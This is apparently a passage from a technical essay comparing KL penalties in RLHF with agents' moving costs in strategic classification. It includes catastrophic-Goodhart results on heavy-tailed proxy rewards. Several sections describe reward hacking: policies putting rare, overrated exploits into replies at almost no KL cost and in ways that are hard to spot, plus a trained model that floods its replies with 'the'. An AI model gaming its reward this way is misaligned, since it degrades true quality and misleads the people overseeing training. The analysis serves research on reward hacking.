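Each response has a high cost under the other measure. The spike puts a third of the population on a single score that has zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the KL divergence is infinite. If the evaluator rounds scores down, the divergence becomes finite, at 1.01 nats for rounding to tenths and 1.71 for hundredths. The rescaled distribution has a divergence of only 0.31 nats. Moving people to produce the spike takes an average squared move of 0.13. Moving them to produce the rescaled distribution would take at least 0.38, because the average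 score rises by 0.62 and the average squared move can't be less than the square of that.

The rescaled distribution can't come from exact best responses, which would have left an empty stretch below the threshold, but it could come from some other kind of individual behaviour. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, if we allow complicated enough rules of behaviour, individual responses can account for any change in a continuous population that leaves the share of each true label the same. An analyst with only "before" and "after" histograms can therefore rule out exact best responses, but would have to follow individuals to find out whether anybody moved.

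People can also rescale a distribution by trying again. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023), someone whose post a social media filter rejects submits a new version, which the model treats as a fresh draw from the original distribution. If everyone who scores below 1 in our example gets one fresh draw, the density above 1 rises to 1.84 times its old value, the density below 1 falls to 0.84 times its old value, and 29 per cent pass.

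### Moving and reweighting together

A loan broker might send the bank more clients who are close to the threshold and also lend them the few hundred dollars they need to reach it. Measuring this combination requires a cost that covers both changes. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) defines one for planners who want to prepare for the worst distribution near the one they have observed. It gives every outcome a weight as well as a position. The weights start at 1 and must still average 1 after the change, and the cost includes changes in weight as well as in position. The worst distribution can therefore differ from the original in both its outcomes and their probabilities.

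*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives a specific version, in which going from position ξ′ and weight u′ to position ξ and weight u costs

u · c(ξ, ξ′) + max{ 0, φ(u) − φ(u′) }.

The first term is the moving cost, multiplied by the new weight because more people have to make the move. The second is a penalty for the change in weight. If φ(u) is β(u ln u − u + 1), then φ(1) is zero and the average of the second term is β times the KL divergence between the old and new weights.

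We can apply this to the population with the prize at 1, keeping the squared-distance cost and a β of 0.60. The value of each starting score is the prize minus the cost of reaching the threshold, or zero if the prize isn't worth the move. Tilting raises the weight of starting scores with high values, and agents who start between 0 and 1 then move to the threshold. The pass rate is 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for either strategy alone. About 45 per cent of the population ends up at exactly 1, a larger spike than before.

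### When the two costs agree

The spike depends on the reward being yes-or-no. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that someone who just misses the threshold gets no more than someone far below it, and that this discontinuity is specific to classification. With a graded reward, the two costs can lead to exactly the same predicted change.

Suppose that each unit of score is worth 1 point and that scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting then slides the whole bell curve up by σ²/β. If moving a distance d costs kd², each person gains d − kd² and does best with a move of 1/(2k), wherever they start. The bell curve again slides up without changing shape. The two shifts are equal if

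k = β / (2σ²).

Moving a population and reweighting it to get the same shift can cost the same. Shifting a normal distribution by d takes d²/(2σ²) nats, and multiplying this by β gives kd², the cost of moving each agent by d, when k = β/(2σ²). With σ at 1, β at 0.5 and k at 0.25, both responses raise the average score by 2 and cost 1 point on average. Both start from the same distribution and end at the same one, so no amount of data on those distributions would show whether the population moved or someone reweighted it.

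The match is lost if the spread of the reference changes while β and k stay the same.

| Standard deviation of the reference | Shift with the KL penalty | Shift with the moving cost | KL divergence of a shift of 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 | 200 |

The KL penalty depends on how widely scores vary in the reference distribution, whereas an applicant's moving cost doesn't depend on how much other applicants vary. A shift of 2 is penalized heavily when the reference is narrow, because it leads to scores that almost never occurred before and the density ratios are enormous, but much less when the reference is wide and such scores were already common. The same β therefore barely restrains a policy whose outputs varied widely before training, but keeps a nearly deterministic policy from changing much.

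With several features, the KL penalty also weights changes to each one differently. If the reference is a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, shifting it by a vector d produces a KL divergence of ½ dᵀΣ⁻¹d nats. This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, one of the costs that researchers use in strategic classification, with Σ as the price matrix S. Suppose the bank gives 3 points per thousand dollars of savings and 4 per thousand of investments, and the two are independent, with standard deviations of 2 thousand dollars for savings and 1 thousand for investments. Under a squared Euclidean cost, applicants raise savings and investments in the ratio 3 to 4. Under a KL penalty, each weight is multiplied by its feature's variance, so the ratio is 12 to 4, and most of the gaming is in savings, the feature that already varied more.

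The exact match also requires a change that is a pure shift. Gozlan and Léonard present Talagrand's inequality, which says that if the reference is a standard normal distribution, then for any new distribution

W₂² ≤ 2 × KL,

where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance of order 2. Shifts make the two sides equal, and according to *Information Constrained Optimal Transport* (2020) nothing else does. Suppose that training keeps the average score at 0 but narrows the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The average squared move is 0.81, the same as for a shift of 0.9. But a shift of 0.9 takes 0.405 nats, and the narrowing takes 1.81. If the narrowing continues until all the scores are 0, the average squared move rises only to 1, while the KL divergence grows without limit. A quadratic moving cost with the matching k is therefore a much weaker defence against a collapse in variety than the KL penalty it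 matches for shifts.

*Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) states the inequality in a form that covers other references:

(α/2) × W₂² ≤ KL.

The constant α depends on the reference distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is 1/σ². Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raises α from 1 to 100, which is why a shift of 2 takes 200 nats instead of 2 in the table.

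### A bound in one direction

Talagrand's inequality is one of several results that guarantee a small transport cost when the KL divergence is small. A simpler one holds whenever the distance between outcomes is bounded. The largest possible distance is the diameter of the space, which is 50 edits in the example with three answers.

The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move, and none of it has to travel further than the diameter. This gives a bound that *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) writes as W₁ ≤ D × TV, where D is the diameter and TV is the total variation distance. The Csiszár–Kullback–Pinsker inequality, which Gozlan and Léonard prove, says that TV² is at most half the KL divergence. Together they give

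W₁ ≤ D × √( KL / 2 ).

Suppose that training raises the different answer from 5 to 6 per cent of replies. This takes 0.00099 nats, so the bound is 1.11 edits per reply, while the true transport cost is 0.5 edits. Mofakhami and colleagues cite a similar bound that uses the chi-squared divergence, which is also an average based on density ratios. That bound is 1.15 edits here.

The bound is useful only for small divergences. At 2 nats it equals the diameter, which is already the maximum for any change. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for 24 tokens is well above that, but it averages only a third of a nat per token. If we count any change of token as a distance of 1, the bound at that average means that, on average, at most 41 per cent of the probability for the next token can have moved to other tokens.

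If there is no limit on how far apart feature values can be, a tiny KL divergence can go with a huge transport cost. Suppose one applicant in a hundred has $10 million and the rest have almost nothing. Raising the share of millionaires to two in a hundred takes only 0.004 nats, but the transport cost is about $100,000 per applicant. If the rich applicants had $100 million instead, the transport cost would be ten times as high and the KL divergence would be the same. Talagrand's inequality avoids this problem because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that making them common takes many nats.

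A small transport cost doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If the near-copy's reference probability were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence of always giving it would be 27.6 nats instead of 13.8, but the transport cost would still be about 3.45 edits.

The W₁ distance can shrink while the KL divergence stays fixed, even without rare outcomes. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) describes a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density 1 + sin(2πnx), which has n waves around the uniform density and is never more than twice it. As n grows, the waves get narrower, so probability moves a shorter distance from trough to crest. The W₁ distance from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), which is 0.159 for one wave and 0.0016 for a hundred. The KL divergence is 0.307 nats for any number of waves, because their height doesn't change.

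Texts can't differ by less than one edit, so this case can't arise for them. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves that with finitely many outcomes, the transport cost is at least the total variation distance times the smallest distance between two outcomes. If a model's transport cost is 0.01 edits per reply, at most 1 per cent of the probability can have moved. But this doesn't limit the KL divergence. If 1 per cent of replies move to an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻¹², the KL divergence is 0.22 nats, and if the reference probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is 2.25 nats. Limiting the average number of edits therefore limits how often replies change, but not how improbable the new replies were under the reference policy.

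### Gaming and improvement can cost the same

Neither cost includes the quality that the score is meant to measure, so neither can tell gaming from improvement unless gaming happens to be rarer or to require a larger move than improvement does.

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer in one reply in a thousand, and equally often produces an exploit, a worthless reply that the reward model overrates. If the reward model scores both 5 points above an ordinary answer and β is 1, tilting raises each of them to 11.5 per cent of replies. The KL penalty treats them identically because their reference probabilities and rewards are the same.

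A KL penalty favours improvement when exploits are much rarer than good answers. That rarity seems plausible for strange strings of tokens, but less so for flattery, which a model may have learned from human writing. Suppose an excellent answer has a reference probability of 1 per cent and earns 5 extra points, while an exploit has a probability of one in a million and earns 10. With β at 1, the excellent answer makes up 59 per cent of replies and the exploit 0.9 per cent. With β at 0.5, the excellent answer makes up 31 per cent and the exploit 69 per cent. The exploit overtakes the excellent answer when β falls below 0.54, the difference in rewards divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. A developer can't calculate this threshold without knowing which outputs are exploits and how much the reward model overrates them.

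Distance is also a poor guide to whether a change is gaming or real improvement. A single edit can correct a wrong digit and make a calculation right, or it can add a word that the reward model overrates. When people respond to a classifier, gaming is often easier than improving. In their credit scoring experiments, Mofakhami and colleagues treat the number of open credit lines as easy to change without affecting the true label, and monthly income as a cause of that label. An applicant who needs a few more points will usually find it easier to open a credit line than to get a raise.

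Studying and gaming a test can also take the same effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who can learn the material, learn tricks that work only on that test format, or cheat. If an hour spent on any of these adds 2 points, a student who is 10 points short needs five hours whichever she chooses, and she ends up with the same score.

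Kleinberg and Raghavan add a step in which effort produces features, and ask when an evaluator can choose a rule that leads people to put in the kind of effort the evaluator wants. Suppose an hour of study adds 1 point to a written test and 1 to an oral one, while an hour of learning tricks adds 3 to the written test and nothing to the oral. Tricks are the better use of time if only the written test counts, but studying is better if the oral test has more than twice the weight of the written one. The evaluator can change the weights without making an hour of either activity harder or easier for the student, but has to know how much each activity raises each score.

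The same move can be gaming or improvement, depending on whether it changes the true label. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* compares a model in which true labels never change with one in which they follow the new features. Suppose an applicant raises her savings from 3.1 to 5 thousand dollars at a cost of 1.9. Before anyone games the rule, 40 per cent of people with 3.1 thousand repay their loans, and 55 per cent of people with 5 thousand do. Her cost and best response are the same in both models. If labels are fixed, her chance of repaying is still 40 per cent, and the bank should have rejected her. If labels follow features, her chance rises to 55 per cent, and the bank was right to accept her. In the second model, a quarter of those who would have defaulted repay because of the move (15 percentage points out of 60).

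The bank's best rule depends on whether labels stay fixed or follow the features when people change them. If there is one feature and the chance of repayment always increases with it, the threshold that minimises errors when labels follow features is at least as high as the ordinary threshold and no higher than the best threshold for fixed labels. But the model in which labels follow features assumes that savings predict repayment equally well after people have changed them on purpose. This could hold for someone who has learned to spend less, but is unlikely to hold for someone who has borrowed money from a cousin for a week.

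To decide between these cases, the bank needs to know what causes repayment. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) represents this knowledge as a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. It then assumes costs based on weighted norms and looks for linear classifiers that lead people to put their effort where the bank wants it. The cost helps predict what people will do, but the bank has to decide separately which efforts are desirable. Finding a suitable classifier can be computationally difficult even when everyone knows the rule and the graph. People who know less may put their effort somewhere else.

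## When the penalty fails to bound the gain from gaming

A cost that doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement might still limit how much anyone can gain by gaming, but only if score minus cost has a finite upper bound. Whether a KL penalty meets this condition depends on how rare high rewards are under the reference policy. For a moving cost, it depends on how fast the score rises with distance.

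### The tail of the reward

With a KL penalty, the best value is β ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy. If the reward has a maximum, Z is finite and the best value can't exceed that maximum. Otherwise, whether Z is finite depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a reward above t falls as t grows.

| Reward under the reference policy | Best value with a KL penalty |
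|---|---|
| Normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σ²/(2β) for every β |
| Probability of a reward above t is e^(−t) | β ln( β/(β − 1) ) if β is above 1, otherwise infinite |
| Probability of a reward above t is t^(−2), for t above 1 | Infinite for every β |

The best value in the second row is 1.39 when β is 2 and 4.66 when β is 1.01, and it has no limit when β is 1 or less. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The distribution in the third row is heavy-tailed, so no penalty weight is large enough to limit the best value.

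A fixed budget of nats is safer than a penalty when the tail is exponential. With a budget of 1 nat, a policy can raise the average reward in the second row from 1 to at most 3.15. But in the third row, any budget above zero allows an unlimited average reward.

### A rare output with a huge reward

The average reward in the third row is 2, and one output in 10¹² has a reward above a million. Suppose that training raises the share of such outputs to one in a thousand and keeps all other proportions the same. The price is

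0.001 × ln(10⁹) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

Each of these outputs has a reward above one million, so together they add at least 1,000 to the average reward. Here they add about 2,000, because rewards above one million average two million. Even with β at 10,000, the penalty is only 197 points.

The policy can get the same gain for less by aiming higher and succeeding less often.

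| Rewards made more common | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 thousand | 0.1 | 1.52 | 2,000 |
| Above 1 million | 0.001 | 0.0197 | 2,000 |
| Above 1 billion | 0.000001 | 0.000027 | 2,000 |

In the second row, the probability grows by a factor of a billion, but the divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, 20.7, weighted by the one-in-a-thousand frequency of such replies. Someone who read a hundred replies from this policy would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

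This doesn't work with the exponential tail. Giving rewards above 1,000 a probability of 0.001 takes 0.99 nats and adds 1 point to the average. Giving rewards above a million a probability of one in a million still takes about 1 nat to add 1 point, because the logarithm of the density ratio grows as fast as the reward. The threshold for that distribution is therefore a β of 1.

Best-of-n selection is also much less vulnerable, because it can't make any output more than n times as probable as before. If no density ratio can exceed M, the most a policy can do is use only the top 1/M of outputs, which have an average reward of 2√M with the t^(−2) tail. Choosing the best of 8,100 outputs takes 8 nats, about 400 times as many as the change to one reply in a thousand, but it raises the average reward only to about 160. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed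 Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ), with θ above zero, where the gain from best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ).

### When a moving cost sets no limit

With a moving cost, the population's best value is the average of the best each agent can get on her own, so a single agent is enough to show the problem. Suppose her score is the square of her position, she starts at 0, and the penalty is k per unit of distance. Moving a distance d then gives her d² − kd. If k is 1,000, every move shorter than 1,000 units loses points. But a move of 2,000 units adds 4 million to her score for a penalty of 2 million, and the net gain keeps growing with distance. Raising k lengthens the break-even distance, but the net gain still has no maximum.

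The value is finite if the score doesn't outgrow the cost. Suppose moving a distance d costs kd, and the score at any position is at most A plus B times its distance from some fixed point. If k is at least B, a move raises this bound by no more than the move costs, so an agent's best payoff is at most A plus B times her starting distance from that point. The population's average is then finite if the average starting distance is. When the score and the cost both grow as squares, whether the gain is bounded depends on their coefficients. With a score of x² and a cost of kd², an agent who starts at x gains x²/(k − 1) if k is above 1. If k is below 1, her gain has no limit.

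Either cost can fail where the other works.

| Case | Best value with a KL penalty | Best value with a moving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score equals position, the probability of starting above t is t^(−2), and moving costs kd² | Infinite for every β | 2 + 1/(4k) |
| Score is position squared, everyone starts between 0 and 1, and moving costs kd | At most 1 | Infinite for every k |

In the first case, high scores already occur often enough to exploit by reweighting, but each agent gains only 1/(4k) by moving, wherever she starts. In the second case, the KL penalty rules out positions above 1 because they are outside the support, but an agent can move as far as she likes.

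A limit on the average distance agents move can fail in the same way as a limit in nats. If a million agents start at 0 and may move 1 unit on average, a planner can send one of them a million units away. If the score is position squared, that agent scores 10¹², which raises the average score by a million.

A cap on each agent's move prevents this. With a cap of 3 units, nobody who starts at 0 can score above 9. More generally, if no agent can raise her score by more than G within her cap, the average can't rise by more than G, even if the score is unbounded and the starting scores are heavy-tailed.

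### Catastrophic Goodhart

An infinite proxy reward would be harmless if true quality rose with it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and ask what happens to V.

Their first theorem generalises the t^(−2) example. Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution and has a finite average. Then for any chosen number and any positive bound, some other distribution has an average reward above that number and a KL divergence from the reference below that bound. The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, then lets t grow. The average rises by at least c in the limit. The divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over the reference probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence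 goes to zero.

The result extends to language models, assuming that each step only adds the chosen token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

A second theorem shows that if true quality, V, is light-tailed under the reference policy, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. So if the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed while V is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and essentially no improvement in V. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

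The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence will both keep growing, in which case true quality might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They argue informally that once exploits yield huge rewards, a policy gains more by sacrificing quality to make its exploits more extreme than by making them less frequent.

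With light tails, true quality can rise without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues reach this conclusion for errors that are independent of quality, when both are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. Exponential tilting shows why. Since e^((X+V)/β) is the product of e^(X/β) and e^(V/β), the policy tilts quality just as it would if there were no error. If V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, tilting raises average quality by 1/β and average error by 4/β. Only a fifth of the increase in the proxy is then real, but quality still grows without limit as β shrinks. The argument requires tails lighter than every exponential, because with a tail like e^(−t) the problem has no solution once β falls to 1.

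They find the same division when a system accepts only outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the accepted outputs end up no better than average, because a very high score is nearly always due to the error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the quality of accepted outputs rises without limit.

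Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most cases, they gave true quality twice the standard deviation of the error. True quality kept rising when the errors were normal, but it began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 draws in five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t).

### Errors that depend on quality

Even light-tailed errors can undo the gains from selection if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality, V, is a standard normal variable and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the threshold for acceptance rises, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to 0, because very high scores come more often from mediocre outputs with large errors than from outputs that are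 really that good.

A similar pattern appears in tests of reward models on mathematics and programming problems. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal and the wrong answers' scores have the larger spread, best-of-n will choose a wrong answer almost every time once n is large enough, because the wider distribution produces the highest scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. By the paper's formula, the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's at roughly 3,000 draws.

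Training with a KL penalty has the same weakness. With these numbers, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp( 1/β − 0.28/β² ).

When β is 1, this is 2.05, so accuracy improves. When β is 0.1, it is about 10⁻⁸, and nearly all answers are wrong. The best value is finite in both cases, so a bounded proxy gain doesn't guarantee a good policy.

This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under heavy optimisation even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it.

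### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, which measures how far the largest values exceed a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. For a power-law tail, the estimator approaches a constant as the cutoff rises, and for a t^(−2) tail that constant is 0.5.

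The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was about 0.2 at high cutoffs but fluctuated at lower ones. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to Llama's texts, since nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy.

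Sampling can't rule out a very rare exploit. An output with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear among 16,000 texts, but making it common would still be worthwhile if its reward were large enough. So Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and its probability under Llama was around e^(−1,340). Using it in 1 per cent of replies would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points, which is far too little to be worthwhile. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and may have missed much better ones.

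*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or test whether the distribution's shape parameter stays stable as the threshold changes. This parameter determines whether the tail is heavy, exponential or bounded.

Later work hasn't overturned the 2024 result or settled the question. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. Yano and colleagues found that distributions from extreme value theory fit reward scores reasonably well, but these distributions can have heavy, light or bounded tails.

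In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) calculated Hill estimates for 500 prompts, with 1,024 replies to each, and report reward tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they scaled all rewards to between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many replies score close to the maximum. A KL-penalised problem with bounded rewards always has a finite value, so their result doesn't conflict with that of Kwa and colleagues.

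The tail also depends on the scale of the reward. Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of replies unchanged but turns a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed one. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed reward with a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from the reference, the transformed reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, rose at first and then collapsed. The experiment doesn't measure how often developers encounter heavy-tailed rewards.

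### Real rewards are finite

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and the reward distribution can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

The theorem is still useful for such rewards because a finite maximum can be too high to reduce the gain much. If we cap the reward in the t^(−2) example at 10 million, raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.001 still takes 0.0197 nats and gains about 1,900 points instead of 2,000. If we cap the reward at 1,000, about half of a policy's outputs will get the maximum reward when β is 71. If the rewards instead had a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, β would have to fall to 0.001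 for half of the outputs to score above 1,000.

A low cap on the reward does help. For rewards between 0 and B, Hoeffding's lemma limits the gain after the penalty to B²/(8β), which is 0.125 when B and β are both 1. If B is 1,000 and β is still 1, the limit is 125,000, which is not useful because the reward can't exceed 1,000 anyway.

Kwa and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training Pythia 1B to write replies of at most 256 tokens. The proxy reward was an ordinary reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it filled its replies with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

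Clipping is safe only if very large rewards don't represent real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose true reward is its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping would leave the agent with no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

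## Strategic populations charged by a divergence

A KL penalty can also appear in models of people who game a classifier. In *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) penalize a whole population for its KL divergence from a reference distribution. They attribute this cost to the effort of manipulating features, as when a loan applicant adds or closes credit cards. Most strategic classification models would instead give that applicant a cost for moving their own features, which raises the question of whether a KL divergence can measure individual effort.

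### Aligned and competing objectives

The model has a strategic population, whose features change over time, and a second population, whose features stay fixed. In the classification examples, the strategic people have a true label of 0 and the others have a true label of 1. Let ρ be the distribution of the strategic people's features and ρ̃ the reference distribution, usually their initial distribution. Let f(z, x) be the loss of a classifier with parameters x on a strategic person with features z, which is high when the classifier is likely to accept someone it should reject.

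When the objectives compete, as in credit scoring, the population maximises

average of f(z, x) under ρ − α KL(ρ‖ρ̃) − I(ρ),

where α is the price of one nat, the role that β has in RLHF, and I(ρ) is an interaction term. When the objectives are aligned, the population instead minimises the average loss plus the KL charge and the interaction term. Conger and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where users and designers both want accurate recommendations. In both cases, the classifier's parameters change to reduce its loss on the two populations, plus a quadratic cost for leaving their starting values.

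The interaction term is half the average of W(z − z′) over all pairs of people. If W grows with distance, people draw closer together, and if it shrinks with distance, they spread apart. With one feature and W equal to half the squared distance, the term equals half the population's variance, so people are worse off when they differ from one another.

Conger and colleagues study two extreme timescales for competing objectives. In one, the population responds immediately to a classifier that changes slowly, as when a government rarely updates a policy. In the other, the classifier adjusts immediately to a population that changes slowly, as when an advertising algorithm updates faster than its users change their habits.

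### The population's immediate response

Without the interaction term, the competing objective is the RLHF objective with f in place of the reward. The earlier derivation therefore applies unchanged, and the population's immediate response is exponential tilting:

ρ*(z) = ρ̃(z) e^(f(z, x)/α) / Z.

With aligned objectives, the exponent is −f(z, x)/α. An interaction term subtracts from f the average of W(z − z′) over the new population, so ρ* appears on both sides of the equation and usually has no explicit formula.

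In their one-dimensional simulations, Conger and colleagues use the loss f = ln(1 + e^(bz − x)), which is close to zero well below the classifier's threshold and rises almost linearly above it. Suppose the reference distribution is a standard normal, with b = 3, x = 4.5 and α = 1, which puts the threshold at z = 1.5. Tilting multiplies the reference density by 1 + e^(3z − 4.5). The first term reproduces the original bell curve, and the second produces an identical curve centred at 3. Each curve holds half of the tilted population, whose divergence from the reference is 1.72 nats.

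A squared-distance cost also splits this population in two. If moving a distance d costs 0.5d², which matches this KL penalty for pure shifts, everyone who starts above 0 moves up by almost 3 units and everyone below 0 barely moves. Nobody ends up between 0.04 and 2.96, whereas tilting leaves about 14 per cent of the population between 1 and 2.

### How people move while the population pays in nats

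When the population responds gradually, its distribution follows the steepest ascent of its objective, with the order-2 Wasserstein distance as the measure of how far it has gone. Probability flows between neighbouring feature values, and nobody jumps from 0 to 3. Without the interaction term, the equation for competing objectives is

∂ρ/∂t = −div( ρ ∇[ f − α ln(ρ/ρ̃) ] ),

where ∇ is the slope and div measures the net flow out of each point. People climb the quantity in square brackets. It is high where the classifier makes costly mistakes and low where people have become more common than they were in the reference distribution. The Wasserstein geometry determines the route and the speed, while the KL charge helps determine where the population stops. The charge depends only on the current distribution, so a population that takes a long detour pays no more at the end than one that goes straight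 there.

The KL divergence adds diffusion because it contains the average of ln ρ. The slope of ln ρ is ∇ρ/ρ, and multiplying by ρ leaves ∇ρ, so this part contributes αΔρ to the equation, the same term that describes heat spreading through a metal bar. This diffusion moves probability from crowded values to sparse ones. The other part of the divergence, the average of −ln ρ̃, pulls people back to values that were common in the reference distribution.

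*Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) also writes the model in terms of individual agents. Each agent drifts in response to the classifier and the pull of the reference distribution, and takes random steps whose size grows with √α. A larger α penalizes changes in the distribution more heavily, so a heavier penalty makes individuals move more randomly.

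Suppose there is no classifier, α is 0.1 and the population starts at the reference distribution, a standard normal. The population's distribution never changes, so the KL divergence stays at zero. But after 10 units of time, the average squared distance between an agent and her starting point is 1.26. If the divergence measured effort, this movement would count as no effort.

The same equation also fits people who take no random steps and follow the slope of the quantity in square brackets. At the reference distribution, with no classifier, that slope is zero and nobody moves. In the example with two bell curves, these people keep their original order, so those who started in the upper half end up in the upper half. With random steps, the drift pulls anyone below 1.5 back towards 0, so they can cross only by chance. Both versions give the same distribution, but they differ in who ends up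 in each group and how much effort each person makes.

### Convergence and polarisation

For aligned objectives, Conger and colleagues prove that the population and the classifier converge exponentially fast to a unique steady state if the losses and the interaction are convex and the logarithm of the reference density curves downwards strongly enough. Let λ̃ be the smallest downward curvature of that logarithm, which is 1/σ² for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

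Competing objectives need a further condition, because a convex loss gives people a growing reward for moving further. If Λ is the largest curvature of f in a person's features, the theorems require

αλ̃ > Λ.

When the classifier adjusts immediately, the population's Wasserstein distance from its steady state shrinks at a rate of at least αλ̃ − Λ. When the population responds immediately, the classifier's parameters converge at a rate set by the curvature of its losses and its updating cost. The 2024 paper also covers the case in between, where both change at the same time, and proves that they converge to a unique Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing alone.

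In the 2023 simulations with competing objectives, a population with one peak developed a second peak across the classifier's threshold, which Conger and colleagues call polarisation. When the population responded quickly, many people crossed the threshold, the threshold rose, and some of them moved back. When the classifier adjusted immediately, the second peak grew slowly without overshooting. Both simulations ended with the same distribution.

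The convergence theorems for competing objectives don't cover polarisation, because the condition they assume, αλ̃ > Λ, rules it out. At a steady state without interaction, the logarithm of the population's density is ln ρ̃ + f/α plus a constant, and its curvature is at most −λ̃ + Λ/α. The condition makes this bound negative, so the density has only one peak. With the simulation's values of b = 3 and α = 0.1, Λ is 2.25, and a normal reference would need a standard deviation below 0.21 to meet the condition. The simulations still converged, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

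In another simulation, the classifier kept a fixed parameter of 2.2, although 1.5 would have minimised its initial loss. It started with a higher loss than a classifier that followed gradient descent but ended with a lower one. A bank benefits in the same way when it raises its threshold in advance to account for applicants' response.

### Tests on real and simulated populations

Conger and colleagues applied the model to a study of Colombian census data. Households with a poverty score below 47 qualified for government aid. After the scoring algorithm and threshold became known in 1997, local officials misreported data to lower people's scores, and the distribution developed a sharp drop just above the threshold. The model starts from the 1995 data, treats half of the households as strategic and reproduces the drop in the 1998 data. But Conger and colleagues chose the model's functions so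 that it would end at the 1998 distribution. The match therefore shows only that a KL charge is compatible with that distribution. Officials editing individual scores under a moving cost could also have produced it.

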